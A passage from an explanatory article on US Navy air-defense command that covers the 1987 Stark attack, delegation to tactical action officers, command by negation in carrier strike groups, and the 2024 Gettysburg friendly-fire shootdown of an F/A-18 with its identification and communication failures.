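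So even if the order to fire had come promptly, there might have been nobody ready to carry it out. The Phalanx remained on standby throughout. Days after the attack, Brindel explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the ship normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. But a gun in manual mode needs an attentive operator, and Aegis crews face the same trade-off.

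### Who answered for it

A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. As the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports, Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, instead gave both men letters of reprimand at an "admiral's mast", a disciplinary proceeding without a trial. Both acknowledged in writing that they were accountable for the ship's inadequate protection. Brindel retired at his own request but at the lower rank of commander, which would cost him about $100,000 in retirement pay over his expected lifetime. Moncrief resigned. The Navy handled the executive officer's case separately because the allegations were less serious.

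Kelso's reasons for leniency included the unexpected source of the attack, the two officers' extraordinary efforts to save the ship, and the distress that long trials would cause the victims' families and the crew.

The charges had concerned dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness, so the captain could lose his career over the attack even though he was in his cabin and gave no order during it. Under delegation, the TAO answered for the watch, and the captain still answered for the state of the ship and its team.

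In the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*, Brindel complained that the investigation "didn't go high enough" and had not scrutinized his superiors. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis gives this complaint some support. It suggests that the command in the gulf, worried about mines and political incidents, may have encouraged a general restraint that slowed the crew's recognition of a threat. According to the same analysis, however, the Sharp report found the rules of engagement sufficient for the Stark to defend itself, and faulted Brindel for failing to provide "combat-oriented leadership". Both criticisms could be right, since the fleet command's caution does not explain why a console was left unmanned.

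### Seconds against judgment

The main reason for delegation is time. Suppose a captain needs 90 seconds to answer the telephone, reach CIC and understand the situation. The supersonic missile in the earlier example, detected at 15 miles, hits the ship in 36 seconds. If only the captain may release weapons and the captain is asleep, the crew must either accept the hit or leave the decision to the computers.

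Track 4127, by contrast, took twelve minutes to reach the ship, which is plenty of time to call the captain, who normally has more experience than the TAO and may know more about the political situation. Another reason to call is that the shot could kill people who pose no threat. The Stark's team also had time, since a call at 9:03 would have reached the captain's cabin four minutes before the first launch. By 9:07, the same 90 seconds would have used up most of the time before impact.

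Keeping the decision with the captain gives the ship a second and usually better judgment. Accountability is a weaker reason to do so, because the captain answers for the shot either way. On the Stark, Brindel had asked about the aircraft at least twice and seems to have been more worried about it than his TAO was. He might have acted sooner if someone had told him about the radar contact, although he had gone to his cabin knowing the aircraft was on its way.

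One compromise is to let the TAO fire at missiles but require the captain's approval to fire at aircraft. This would prevent some terrible mistakes, but a ship could lose its best chance to defend itself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, the Stark could have used its main weapon, the Standard missile, against the aircraft but not against the Exocets. A TAO who had to wait for a missile to appear would have lost the chance to use it. The compromise is less dangerous for Aegis ships because they can shoot down anti-ship missiles, but it still gives the attacker the first shot.

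It seems better to separate the TAO's duty to call the captain from the permission to fire. A captain can require a call whenever an unidentified aircraft comes within, say, 50 miles, and still let the TAO fire if the captain cannot be reached in time. Calling takes some of the TAO's attention but does not reduce the TAO's authority. Such a rule would probably have helped the Stark more than broader release authority, since its TAO never got as far as deciding whether to fire.

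Written authority also does not determine how free an officer feels to use it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, authority "does not equal expectation." Montgomery describes a similar tension from about twenty years later, when she stood bridge watches on an aircraft carrier in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian speedboats made threatening approaches while the carrier operated under rules of engagement that the fleet nicknamed "disciplined restraint". A TAO who has heard for months that the worst outcome is an unnecessary shot may hesitate even with full written authority.

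The Navy investigated the Stark because the ship was hit. Other TAOs in the gulf presumably also waited as Iraqi aircraft approached, but those aircraft turned away and nobody wrote a report. The attack is good evidence that a qualified watch can fail to use the time it has, but a single case doesn't show how often that happens or how many harmless aircraft a quicker TAO would have shot down.

### Qualifying as a TAO

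Delegation makes more sense if the officer receiving the authority has practiced using it. *This is the TAO* (Okerman, 2019) describes how officers qualified as TAO on the aircraft carrier John C. Stennis, which has a different self-defense system from Aegis. They took a six-week course in Dahlgren, Virginia, which covered the system and some practical scenarios. On board, they qualified first as watch officers in the combat direction center, the ship's equivalent of CIC, then as air-defense weapons coordinators, and finally as TAOs. The onboard steps typically took six to twelve months.

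Any officer on the Stennis could ask to enter the program, and the ship's cryptologic warfare officer had qualified. The officer in charge of the center told Okerman that if the ship gets into trouble, the tactical action officer and the officer of the deck are both accountable.

The Navy introduced a nine-week Aegis Tactical Action Officer course, which the Naval Education and Training Command described in April 2021. Students spend at least 80 percent of the course in a simulated CIC. The training center's commander said that missile-defense classes had historically been about 80 percent technical and 20 percent tactical, although most students needed the tactical part.

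The course concentrates on four posts: the TAO, the air-defense coordinator, the surface warfare coordinator and the ballistic missile defense officer. Each has a mentor with operational experience in that area, and the rest of the class fills the supporting posts. Students start by following single threats from detection to engagement, and practice labeling contacts as friendly, neutral, suspect or hostile. Later scenarios add carrier groups, friendly fighters and ballistic missiles, and the last ones put the team in bad conditions. Instructors grade the students as basic, intermediate, advanced or master.

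This is closer to the real job than a course on how the equipment works, especially because students practice with other people at the consoles. Lieutenant Jack Timberlake, who wrote the article, criticizes Navy publications for preparing crews for "one threat, down one axis" in open ocean on a fine day. However, the article comes from the training center and gives no results from ships at sea. It also emphasizes large missile attacks more than the Stark's problem, a single aircraft that the team had good reason to think was harmless.

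Release authority still depends on the captain, even after an officer completes a course. The surface fleet sets minimum requirements for TAOs to stay proficient after they qualify. On the Stark, the captain had designated both Moncrief and the ensign, in writing, as qualified for their posts, and the investigation did not find that either lacked the formal qualification to be on watch.

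## Command by negation across a strike group

Aegis ships often sail in a carrier strike group, usually an aircraft carrier with several cruisers and destroyers under an admiral. Like a captain on a single ship, the admiral can't direct every response in person, because aircraft, ships and submarines may threaten the group at once. The admiral therefore assigns each type of threat to a subordinate commander, who acts without waiting for approval and reports while the admiral's staff listens. The admiral can overrule the subordinate at any time. The Navy calls this organization composite warfare and the method command by negation.

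### The doctrine and its call signs

Outsiders know the Navy's manual on the subject, Navy Warfare Publication 3-56, mainly from documents that quote or summarize it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018) gives a fairly full account. The admiral, as composite warfare commander, can appoint warfare commanders for air and missile defense, surface, antisubmarine, strike and information warfare. Each receives the authority the job requires and may start actions independently. Coordinators manage shared resources such as aircraft and may not start actions themselves. Several commanders can use different weapons and sensors on one ship, but only one may control its movements.

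Allied navies call command by negation "command by veto." It applies at two levels in air defense, because the air and missile defense commander is subject to it and can also overrule any air-defense action that another ship in the group begins. A captain can also run a single ship this way.

Freedom to act under command by negation depends on plans the group makes beforehand. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tentative Manual for Expeditionary Advanced Base Operations* (2023), commanders issue standing orders in an operational tasking message and update them with a daily intentions message. The officer in tactical command, usually the fleet commander or the admiral, remains responsible for the force even after delegating functions. In the Naval War College paper *Person or Platform*, Navy lieutenant commander Enos (2016) counts 30 unclassified functions that typically go to the air and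 missile defense commander, including setting the criteria for identifying contacts and authorizing weapons release.

The plans also divide the surrounding sea and air into zones. In the middle zone, the group must identify and monitor everything it detects and be able to engage it. The inner zone, or vital area, extends at least as far as the range at which an attacker could release its weapons. The group tries to engage real threats before they enter this area. Near a coast this may be impossible, because the group has to operate within that range from the start.

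Each post has a two-letter radio call sign. The first letter stands for the group and the second for the job, so the air-defense commander of group A is AW, or "Alpha Whiskey". The letters in the table come from *CSG / ESG Air Asset Management*, a Navy training brief (Johns, 2020). The usual holders of each post come from the joint doctrine and the U.S. Naval Reserve Intelligence Program's *Ready-for-Sea Handbook*, which is undated but was written after the Cold War.

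| Letter | Post | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| B (Bravo) | Composite warfare commander | The admiral, aboard the carrier |
| W (Whiskey) | Air and missile defense commander | A cruiser's captain |
| Z (Zulu) | Sea combat commander, for surface and undersea warfare together | The commander of the destroyer squadron |
| P (Papa) | Strike warfare commander | The commander of the carrier's air wing |
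| Q (Quebec) | Information warfare commander | A specialist officer aboard the carrier |
| R (Romeo) | Air resource element coordinator | The carrier's captain, through watch officers |

A call sign belongs to the post, so the officer on watch answers to it when the commander is asleep. Someone who hears "Whiskey" on the radio may not know whether the cruiser's captain or a lieutenant is speaking.

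The battle watch captain stands watch for the admiral in the carrier's flag command center and can overrule the warfare commanders on the admiral's behalf. "Captain" is the name of the watch and not necessarily the officer's rank, so a battle watch captain may have to overrule, within seconds, a cruiser captain who is senior in rank.

### Cold War origins and early criticism

Captain P. J. Doerr gives the doctrine's history in the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986). Captain Stuart Landersman, a destroyer squadron commander, devised it in the Pacific Fleet in the late 1970s. Air defense had had its own commander, "Alpha Whiskey", for decades, but junior officers aboard the carrier kept track of submarines and surface ships with little senior guidance. Landersman wanted experienced officers to command anti-submarine and surface warfare too.

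The Navy was then preparing to fight Soviet submarines, warships and missile-armed land-based bombers in the Norwegian Sea and the northwest Pacific. Doerr argued that a single commander could not keep detailed control over such an area when fast weapons left only tens of minutes for decisions. Ships would also limit their radio and radar transmissions to avoid detection, so they would need pre-planned responses they could carry out without talking to anyone. Doerr expected commanders to talk much more once the fighting began.

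The Navy designed command by negation partly for times when a ship could not report and an admiral could not reply. The admiral cannot veto an action at such times, so the subordinate cannot take silence as approval and has only the plan to follow.

Doerr was answering surface officers who disliked the doctrine, including another captain, R. C. Powers, who had criticized it six months earlier. By Doerr's account, the critics thought that it turned commanders into staff officers and admirals' staffs into writers of formatted messages, and that command by exception discouraged initiative. Doerr replied that it encouraged initiative, since each warfare commander passed much of the execution down to individual ships. He conceded that with one carrier and five escorts it often meant "too much organization and too much delegation".

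Doerr had commanded antisubmarine warfare under the doctrine and was a carrier group's chief of staff, so he was not a neutral source. His evidence was also thin. He cited Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 but admitted that the Navy had seldom tried the doctrine in realistic conditions.

One lasting criticism is that two warfare commanders may want the same destroyer in different places, because most warships can do several jobs. In a piece printed with Doerr's article, Commander George Galdorisi imagined a planning conference where the commanders argue over who "owns" the destroyers until the admiral walks in. The U.S. Naval Reserve Intelligence Program also lists conflicting tasks without clear priorities as a limitation of the doctrine.

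### What silence means under each arrangement

Under positive control, a superior must approve each action before the subordinate takes it. The table compares this with command by negation and with a person supervising Aegis in automatic mode.

| | Positive control | Command by negation | Supervised automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior or supervisor stays silent | No shot | The subordinate fires | The system fires |
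| The superior or supervisor cannot get through | No shot, except in self-defense | The subordinate follows the standing orders | The system follows its doctrine statements |
| Who can have doubts about the target | Superior and subordinate | Superior and subordinate | Supervisor only |

Positive control protects friendly and neutral aircraft better, because two people have to make the same mistake before the ship fires on one. It also puts the ship at greater risk, since either person can stop a necessary shot by being slow or out of contact. As with the Aegis engagement modes, the right choice depends on which mistake is more likely and more harmful.

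The doctrine allows both command by negation and positive control. The U.S. Naval Reserve Intelligence Program notes that tight rules of engagement may require the admiral to keep more direct control, and Doerr pointed out that an admiral can keep any function rather than delegate it. A group might use negation for sea-skimming missiles and positive control for aircraft, much as a crew can set different doctrine statements for different tracks.

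In command by negation, as in automatic mode, an objection has to arrive before the shot becomes irreversible. But a human subordinate, unlike the computers, can notice something the plan left out, ask a question or wait ten seconds. That advantage disappears if the subordinate treats the standing orders as a checklist and takes the commander's silence as proof that the target is correct.

### When silence can count as consent

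Suppose a cruiser reports that it is about to engage a track, and the carrier does not reply. The silence is reassuring only if someone on the carrier would have objected to a bad shot. To object, that person must have heard and understood the report, known something the cruiser's crew did not, and had time to speak.

Hearing is the easiest of these to check, because the carrier can acknowledge the report, but it should not be assumed. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three officers of Carrier Strike Group Eight, describe having to find new technical solutions so that their information warfare commander could monitor radio circuits in parts of the ship that had none. They also sketch a fictional attack in which the air-defense commander's satellite voice circuit fails just as a missile warning arrives, while the admiral is asleep. The battle watch captain cannot tell whether the cause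 is a fault, interference or jamming. People on the other ship would be unable to distinguish the silence of a dead circuit from consent.

According to the U.S. Naval Reserve Intelligence Program, keeping the tactical picture requires communications to pass information, displays to hold it and a watch staff to interpret it. A report such as "engaging track 4131" means little to an officer who has been following a submarine and has not looked at that track. An acknowledgment proves that the officer heard the report, but not that they understood it. If the cruiser's team also explains why they consider the track hostile, the officer on the carrier can check that reasoning.

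The carrier needs separate information to catch the cruiser's mistakes. If the cruiser enters a wrong identity and the data links send it to the carrier, both ships see a hostile symbol, and the carrier's agreement is almost no evidence that the identity is correct. But the carrier also has its own flight schedule. In the earlier example, track 4131 is a Navy fighter whose transponder has failed. The cruiser sees an unidentified aircraft closing fast, while the air wing's watch officers know that a fighter is due back from that direction. They can help only if they hear about the engagement or the battle watch captain thinks to ask them.

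The admiral's intelligence staff may also know things the cruiser's crew does not. If nobody outside the cruiser has further evidence, the crew should treat its doubts as unresolved, no matter how many people are listening.

Time is the hardest condition to meet against fast weapons. The invented team in the earlier example needed 23 seconds to veto a shot within one ship. If an exchange with the carrier adds 15 seconds each way, the total is 53 seconds, but the supersonic missile detected at 15 miles hits in 36. For track 4127, someone on the carrier would have to notice the problem while the aircraft was still 24 miles away, which would leave four seconds to spare before the last chance to destroy the interceptor. Even when there is time, people may not use it. When the Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft in 2024, five minutes passed without an order.

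A rough calculation shows how quickly these weaknesses add up. Let *p* be the chance, before the report, that the shot is wrong, and *d* the chance that the carrier would object to a wrong shot. If the carrier never objects to a correct one, then:

**chance the shot is wrong after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

An objection arrives only if all four conditions hold, so *d* is the product of their probabilities, each taken given that the earlier conditions hold. In an invented example, *p* is 10 percent and each condition holds 90 percent of the time. Then *d* is about 66 percent, and silence lowers the risk of a wrong shot to 3.7 percent. If the carrier instead has a 90 percent chance of hearing the report, 70 percent of understanding it, 30 percent of having separate information and 50 percent of having time, *d* is only about 9 percent, and silence lowers the risk from 10 percent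 to 9.1. If even one condition is unlikely to hold, silence barely lowers the risk.

When time allows, a subordinate can reduce this problem by asking a question that requires an answer. "Do you hold any friendly aircraft near this track?" is a better test than announcing an engagement and listening for an objection. In effect, the subordinate briefly returns to positive control for one doubtful track, while the rest of the defense can continue by negation.

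### New information warfare posts

The information warfare commander's duties include electronic warfare, communications and hiding the group from enemy sensors. *Information Warfare Commandos* (2019) describes how the Navy tried a new version of the post on the Abraham Lincoln strike group's staff. A selection board chose the officer, whose first task was to bring together everyone in the group who worked on information warfare, without adding staff.

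Strike Group Eight later added an information warfare tactical action officer, who uses the call sign "Quebec" and stands watch on the commander's behalf. Candidates stand two training watches at each subordinate post and five in the job itself, then face an oral board. Standing orders list what the officer may do, including when he or she may depart from the commander's guidance, and pre-planned responses authorize certain actions in advance.

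Bailey and colleagues report that these officers gave the admiral more options and more time to decide, including against Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. Their account is weak evidence that the position improved decisions, because they created it, want other groups to adopt it, and give no figures. An anonymous reader of a reposted copy of the account, who claimed to have been a battle watch captain, recalled "a little bit of hesitation" in taking reports from the Quebec watch and welcomed the change. If such hesitation is common, better-qualified officers could help get reports accepted, but one comment cannot show how common it is.

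The Marine Corps has proposed adding an expeditionary warfare commander for forces that operate from small bases ashore. Each new commander brings expertise but is also another person the battle watch captain must hear and understand.

### The cruiser captain's two jobs

The air-defense commander is usually the captain of a cruiser and must fight their own ship while directing air defense for the whole group. Cruisers suit the job. According to Enos, their CICs have 20 consoles against a destroyer's 16, they have more room for staff, and their radar transmitters are split between two deckhouses, so one hit is less likely to disable the whole radar. A cruiser's commanding officer also holds the rank of captain and has already commanded a smaller ship, while a destroyer's commanding officer typically holds the rank of commander and is in their first command.

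Enos argues that the Navy should choose a person to command air defense instead of choosing a ship, as it has been doing. A cruiser captain is also responsible for the crew, maintenance, navigation and damage control. The Navy's course for future captains covers mostly non-tactical subjects, and some captains arrive with little air-defense experience. Enos would give the job to an officer who has spent most of a career controlling air defense and can focus on it alone. He notes that a carrier's captain does not also command strike warfare. The comparison is only partly fair, because the U.S. Naval Reserve Intelligence Program describes the carrier's captain as the usual surface warfare commander.

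Captain Steve Coughlin, whom Enos quotes, insists that the air-defense commander work from a dedicated air-defense ship, since positioning that ship correctly is part of the job. The two positions are compatible, because a separate commander could work in the cruiser's CIC while the captain runs the ship.

The double role also removes a check that neither officer discusses in the passages Enos quotes. The air-defense commander listens from another ship when a destroyer is about to fire and can overrule it, but when the cruiser is about to fire, its captain is both responsible for the shot and the air-defense commander who should question it. The cruiser may have a second tactical action officer for the group, but that officer works in the same room, and the Aegis displays that Brintzinghoffer describes serve both the ship's officers and those with duties for the whole force. The only person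 listening with a separate view may therefore be on the carrier.

A separate commander aboard the cruiser would restore some of this check, though the commander would still share the ship's displays. The Navy has taken a smaller step, adding specialists to the team while the captain still holds both jobs. Naval Aviation News (2025) reports that officers from the E-2 Hawkeye, the carrier's radar aircraft, join the air-defense commander's staff and can qualify as air-defense coordinators for the force. One served on the cruiser Philippine Sea in the Red Sea. These officers know how the carrier's aircraft behave and can help the cruiser's crew recognize them.

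The Navy is running out of cruisers. In 2016 Enos counted 22 cruisers and 62 destroyers, which left one cruiser for each carrier strike group. The Navy has since retired many of the cruisers and intends its newest destroyers, the Flight IIIs, to take over much of the cruisers' air-defense work. Doctrine permits this, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend the most capable or experienced air-defense ship and don't require a cruiser. In Johns's brief, either cruisers or destroyers already provide "Whiskey" for amphibious groups.

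Enos considered putting full captains in command of some destroyers so that they could do the job, but warned that this would leave fewer commands for the officers below them. The joint doctrine also describes a separate task force for air and missile defense, between the fleet commander and the tactical commanders, whose staff plans the defense of ships sailing outside any strike group. This relieves captains of some planning, but someone close to the fight must still hear a ship's report and decide whether to overrule it.

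## The 2024 Gettysburg friendly-fire investigation

Early on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other jet. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was also the air-defense commander for the Truman's strike group, so only someone on the carrier could overrule him.

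The Navy released a redacted 152-page report on 4 December 2025. The redactions hide the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the friendly fire to too little training with the strike group, a lack of cohesion across it, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a teammate or superior is making a mistake.

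Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a different explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* ten months before the report. He accepted that the ship's crew had made mistakes but thought faulty software and failures elsewhere in the strike group had done much to cause the shootdown.

### The shots

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla 2026) gives the most detailed public timeline. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, worked from the redacted report but misdates its release by eight months, so his details need some care. His shot times agree with those in *Air Force Times* to within about a minute.

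Both use Zulu time, which is three hours behind local time in the Red Sea. The shots came at about 11:25 p.m. Zulu on 21 December, or 2:25 a.m. local time on the 22nd, which explains why some accounts give the earlier date. Eyer's "around 0300" is about half an hour too late. All times in the table are local.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:49 p.m. | Fighters take off to defend the strike group |
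| 9:15 p.m. | The Gettysburg reports losing the Link 16 data link |
| 9:17 p.m. | Strike aircraft take off to attack Houthi targets in Yemen |
| 9:21 p.m. | An E-2D radar aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles 175 miles away |
| 11:03 p.m. | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons and start back; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after midnight | Link 16 returns; two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
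| 12:51 a.m. | The last strike aircraft lands; two fighter patrols, the refueling aircraft and the E-2D are still flying |
| 2:23 a.m. | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 2:24 to 2:25 a.m. | The Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging, then fires the first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires the second missile |

The first jet was flying at 300 knots and passing 2,000 feet, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. It had been on a refueling mission, according to the Navy's Atlantic air command, cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, though some accounts describe it as returning from the strikes. The second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, was at 5,000 feet and five nautical miles behind, a distance covered in about a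 minute at 300 knots. Both crews had set up their aircraft for landing and turned off their electronic warfare equipment.

The first crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected. The second crew watched the explosion, saw another missile launch, and used their afterburners to speed away from it. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the second missile missed them by about 100 feet. The crew said they saw its motor burn out seconds before it passed behind them and exploded in the water. Their account suggests that luck and flying saved them, although The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated before impact", which might mean that someone on the Gettysburg called it off.

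The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The cruiser's own helicopter was in danger too. According to Shukla, it was approaching the deck when the first missile launched, and the flash washed out the crew's night-vision goggles. The ship waved the helicopter off to one side, then launched the second missile while it was still nearby. A helicopter commander told investigators that there had been no warning, according to a Business Insider account that Ubirata Online reposted.

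### How friendly jets became unknown tracks

The strike group had launched these aircraft, so the Gettysburg's team should have had several ways to recognize them: an encrypted IFF reply, the position messages aircraft send over Link 16, tracks shared by other units, and the flight plan. That night, each of these was either unreliable or unavailable to the watch team.

IFF was the worst problem. Watchstanders described old replies that stayed on the screen, encrypted mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that did not match shared tracks, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven mode 5 faults a day in the preceding week, Shukla reports. In the last five hours, IFF failed and had to restart five times, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. The strike group's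 standing orders required every US ship to have fully working IFF, but its staff did not know about the Gettysburg's failures.

The Washington Times reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new console operators did not know about the IFF fault. Earlier operators had seen the system fail and restart. Their replacements apparently took a missing IFF reply as evidence about the aircraft, though it may only have reflected a problem with the ship's equipment.

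A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates why the team needs to know when IFF is faulty. A hostile missile never sends a valid reply. If working IFF misses 2 percent of replies from friendly aircraft, a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faulty IFF misses 40 percent, it is only 2.5 times as likely. A team that initially sees a 10 percent chance that a track is a missile should be about 85 percent sure after a missing reply if it trusts the equipment, but only about 22 percent sure if it knows about the fault.

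The missing reply mattered even more because the final check before firing depends on one. According to Eyer, the Gettysburg's system automatically sends a mode 5 query before any missile shot and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. This protects friendly aircraft well when their replies get through. When no reply arrives, the check lets the shot proceed, and the team may take that as confirmation that the target is hostile. Eyer adds that the group was under an air warning, which meant ships were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly".

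Link 16 should have given the team a separate way to identify the aircraft, because each aircraft on the link automatically broadcasts its position and identity in PPLI messages. The long outage that evening does not alone explain the shootdown, since the link had been back for about two hours. But investigators listed a PPLI problem among the ship's deficiencies, so the messages may not have reached the operators' screens even after the link returned.

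Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. According to Shukla, CEC, IFF and Link 16 all had known faults at the time of the deployment. The E-2D overhead could have helped, but it had trouble with its own radar.

The ship then had to reduce its SPY-1 radar coverage for the helicopter landing, which Eyer explains as a precaution against harming the helicopter, and restored it only shortly before the shots. Navy Matters (2025), a blog that summarized an interview with Eyer, describes a complete shutdown of the ship's emissions, but the published findings support only a reduction. Even a reduction could make the computers lose a track, and when the radar found the aircraft again, the new track might no longer carry the old identity. This would explain why the Gettysburg "detected" two jets at 2:23 a.m. that had been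 flying near it for some time.

The team also expected no friendly aircraft. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that they had all landed, according to Air Force Times. The last strike aircraft had landed an hour and a half earlier, but fighter patrols and tankers were still in the air. In the invented example, a team that is 90 percent sure a track is a missile should become about 96 percent sure when it gets no reply, even if it knows that the IFF is faulty. Better information about the IFF might therefore not have been enough without better information about the flight schedule.

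### From the consoles to the captain

The identification operators had some evidence that did not depend on IFF. A jet at 300 knots and 2,000 feet is slower and much higher than an anti-ship missile usually flies near its target. Investigators found that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Eyer writes that at least one operator had received a valid mode 5 reply from the first jet before the helicopter landing, and that someone later labeled the new track a "vampire", the code word for an incoming anti-ship missile. If so, the operator who saw the reply could have objected to the label. Press accounts of the Navy's report do not mention this reply.

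Eyer makes a similar claim about electronic warfare. An operator reportedly recognized the jet from its radar signals and reported it by pressing a button rather than speaking. The report then got stuck in the command-and-decision computers. Eyer says the Naval Sea Systems Command, which supplies the software, had known about this type of fault since 2021. A signal that suggests a friend seems less urgent than one that suggests a threat, but it was the more important report in this case. Accounts of the Navy's investigation neither confirm nor rule out this episode.

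Shukla names the air-defense coordinator, the TAO and the captain as participants in the decision to fire. They had one to two minutes between detecting the tracks and firing the first missile. Each could have asked whether the IFF was working or whether the carrier still had aircraft in the air. A Navy officer told reporters that key members of the crew "failed to execute" the steps that would have prevented the shots. So much is redacted that outsiders cannot tell what the coordinator recommended, whether the TAO had doubts, or how to divide the blame between them.

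The captain began the night with a poor understanding of the air plan. The carrier's air wing had rehearsed the strike with its defensive fighters present, but its members could not recall anyone attending on behalf of the air-defense commander. Hodges's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the defensive fighter plan, the zones that fighters and ships' missiles would share, and the ranges for handing a target from one to the other.

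The Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and the group kept some strike aircraft in the air as extra defensive fighters. Hodges told investigators this change "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. As aircraft returned later, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Hodges evidently knew the plan had changed, but his team still believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

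Investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent", but the report almost certainly used "reasonable", which several other outlets quote.

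### Five minutes without an order

The Gettysburg announced the engagement by radio before it fired, as command by negation requires. The battle watch captain on the Truman gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

The carrier's approach controllers had independent grounds to object because they were talking to the first jet and knew it was a friendly aircraft about to land, but they were not listening to air-defense reports. According to Air Force Times, the admiral's staff saw the first sign of serious trouble at 2:25 a.m., when the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, where the display had earlier shown an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but still nobody gave an order.

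Most of those five minutes came too late for the two jets. The second missile launched about 40 seconds after the first. To prevent that launch, the battle watch captain would have had to understand the situation, decide and contact the Gettysburg in less time than the 53 seconds in the earlier hypothetical example. If a hold-fire order had come slightly later, the crew could still have destroyed the missile in flight. The later minutes could have mattered for the third aircraft, or for any other that the crew mistook for a missile.

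Task & Purpose reports that investigators also found the admiral should have stopped the second shot. This is a demanding standard if it required a reaction within 40 seconds, but it is easier to defend if it covers the preceding two hours, when the staff could have told the Gettysburg which aircraft were still flying.

### Forceful backup

According to the report, watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They did not use formal forceful backup, although the Navy had trained and certified them in it. The public summary places this failure on the cruiser, but the report's wording covers the whole group.

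Forceful backup requires a watchstander to state the problem to someone who can stop the shot, identify the track, and repeat the warning until that person answers. The person in charge then has to stop or delay the shot while someone checks. By Eyer's account, the electronic warfare operator entered the information into a computer but did not tell anyone. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get through the noise. Investigators also found that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

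Formal wording helps because the listener knows what to do. A busy TAO who hears "That's a friendly" has to work out which of several tracks the speaker means. "Hold fire, track GB121", using the number from the Gettysburg's own radio call, specifies the action and the target. The Navy also has a code word, "bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire situation. Investigators blamed the "ineffective communication and informality" on poor cohesion and a lack of shared training.

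The finding that people had enough information is partly hindsight. Investigators could compare the logs, radio calls and interviews, but on the night each person had one or two pieces of information and could reasonably assume that someone better placed knew more. An operator just coming on watch may also hesitate to contradict a captain about equipment that everyone believes is working. Investigators considered it possible that "physiological and psychological factors" had impaired the watch team, and Business Insider's account mentions fatigue.

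Stopping an engagement whenever someone objects can be dangerous. The strike group had shot down two real anti-ship missiles and two attack drones during the fighting, and an unfounded objection to one of those engagements could have led to deaths. If there is time, the team can respond to an objection with a short check instead of cancelling the shot, such as asking the carrier whether it has any aircraft on approach. The Gettysburg's team had perhaps a minute to ask that question, and the answer was available on the carrier.

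The third aircraft might be an example of backup that worked, since the ship targeted it and then did not fire. Public accounts do not show whether the ship held fire because an operator objected, the IFF recovered, or the radio calls finally got through.

### Seven days out of 45

People who have seldom worked together find it harder to speak up. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. According to the report, as quoted by Shukla, the cruiser was with the group on 23 percent of the carrier's flying days in the first three months of the deployment. The strike group entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and the Gettysburg followed on the 18th. Three days later, its captain was running air defense during the group's first strike on the Houthis.

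The group had also trained less than planned before deploying. A shortage of refueling ships on the East Coast cut its group sail, in which the ships and aircraft practice together, from ten days to two. A strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration." In a longer exercise, the group might have discovered that the Gettysburg's displays could lose returning aircraft, or that the ship's watch team did not know how the air wing planned to return.

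The division of work made this practice more important. According to Shukla, an officer on the carrier controlled the defensive fighters while the Gettysburg controlled air and missile defense, so the two had to tell each other constantly where the fighters were and what the ships were about to shoot. Shukla concludes that command by negation was a poor fit for a group with known IFF and data-link faults, and that the group needed tighter central control. Tighter control would have protected friendly aircraft better, but the admiral's staff could have imposed it only if they had known how bad the faults were.

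### The case against the captain and Eyer's reply

The report's criticism of the captain appears to contradict itself. Investigators judged the decision to shoot wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, but they also found that his team could not give him an accurate picture. If nobody told him that the IFF had failed or that jets were still in the air, that information was available to him only formally.

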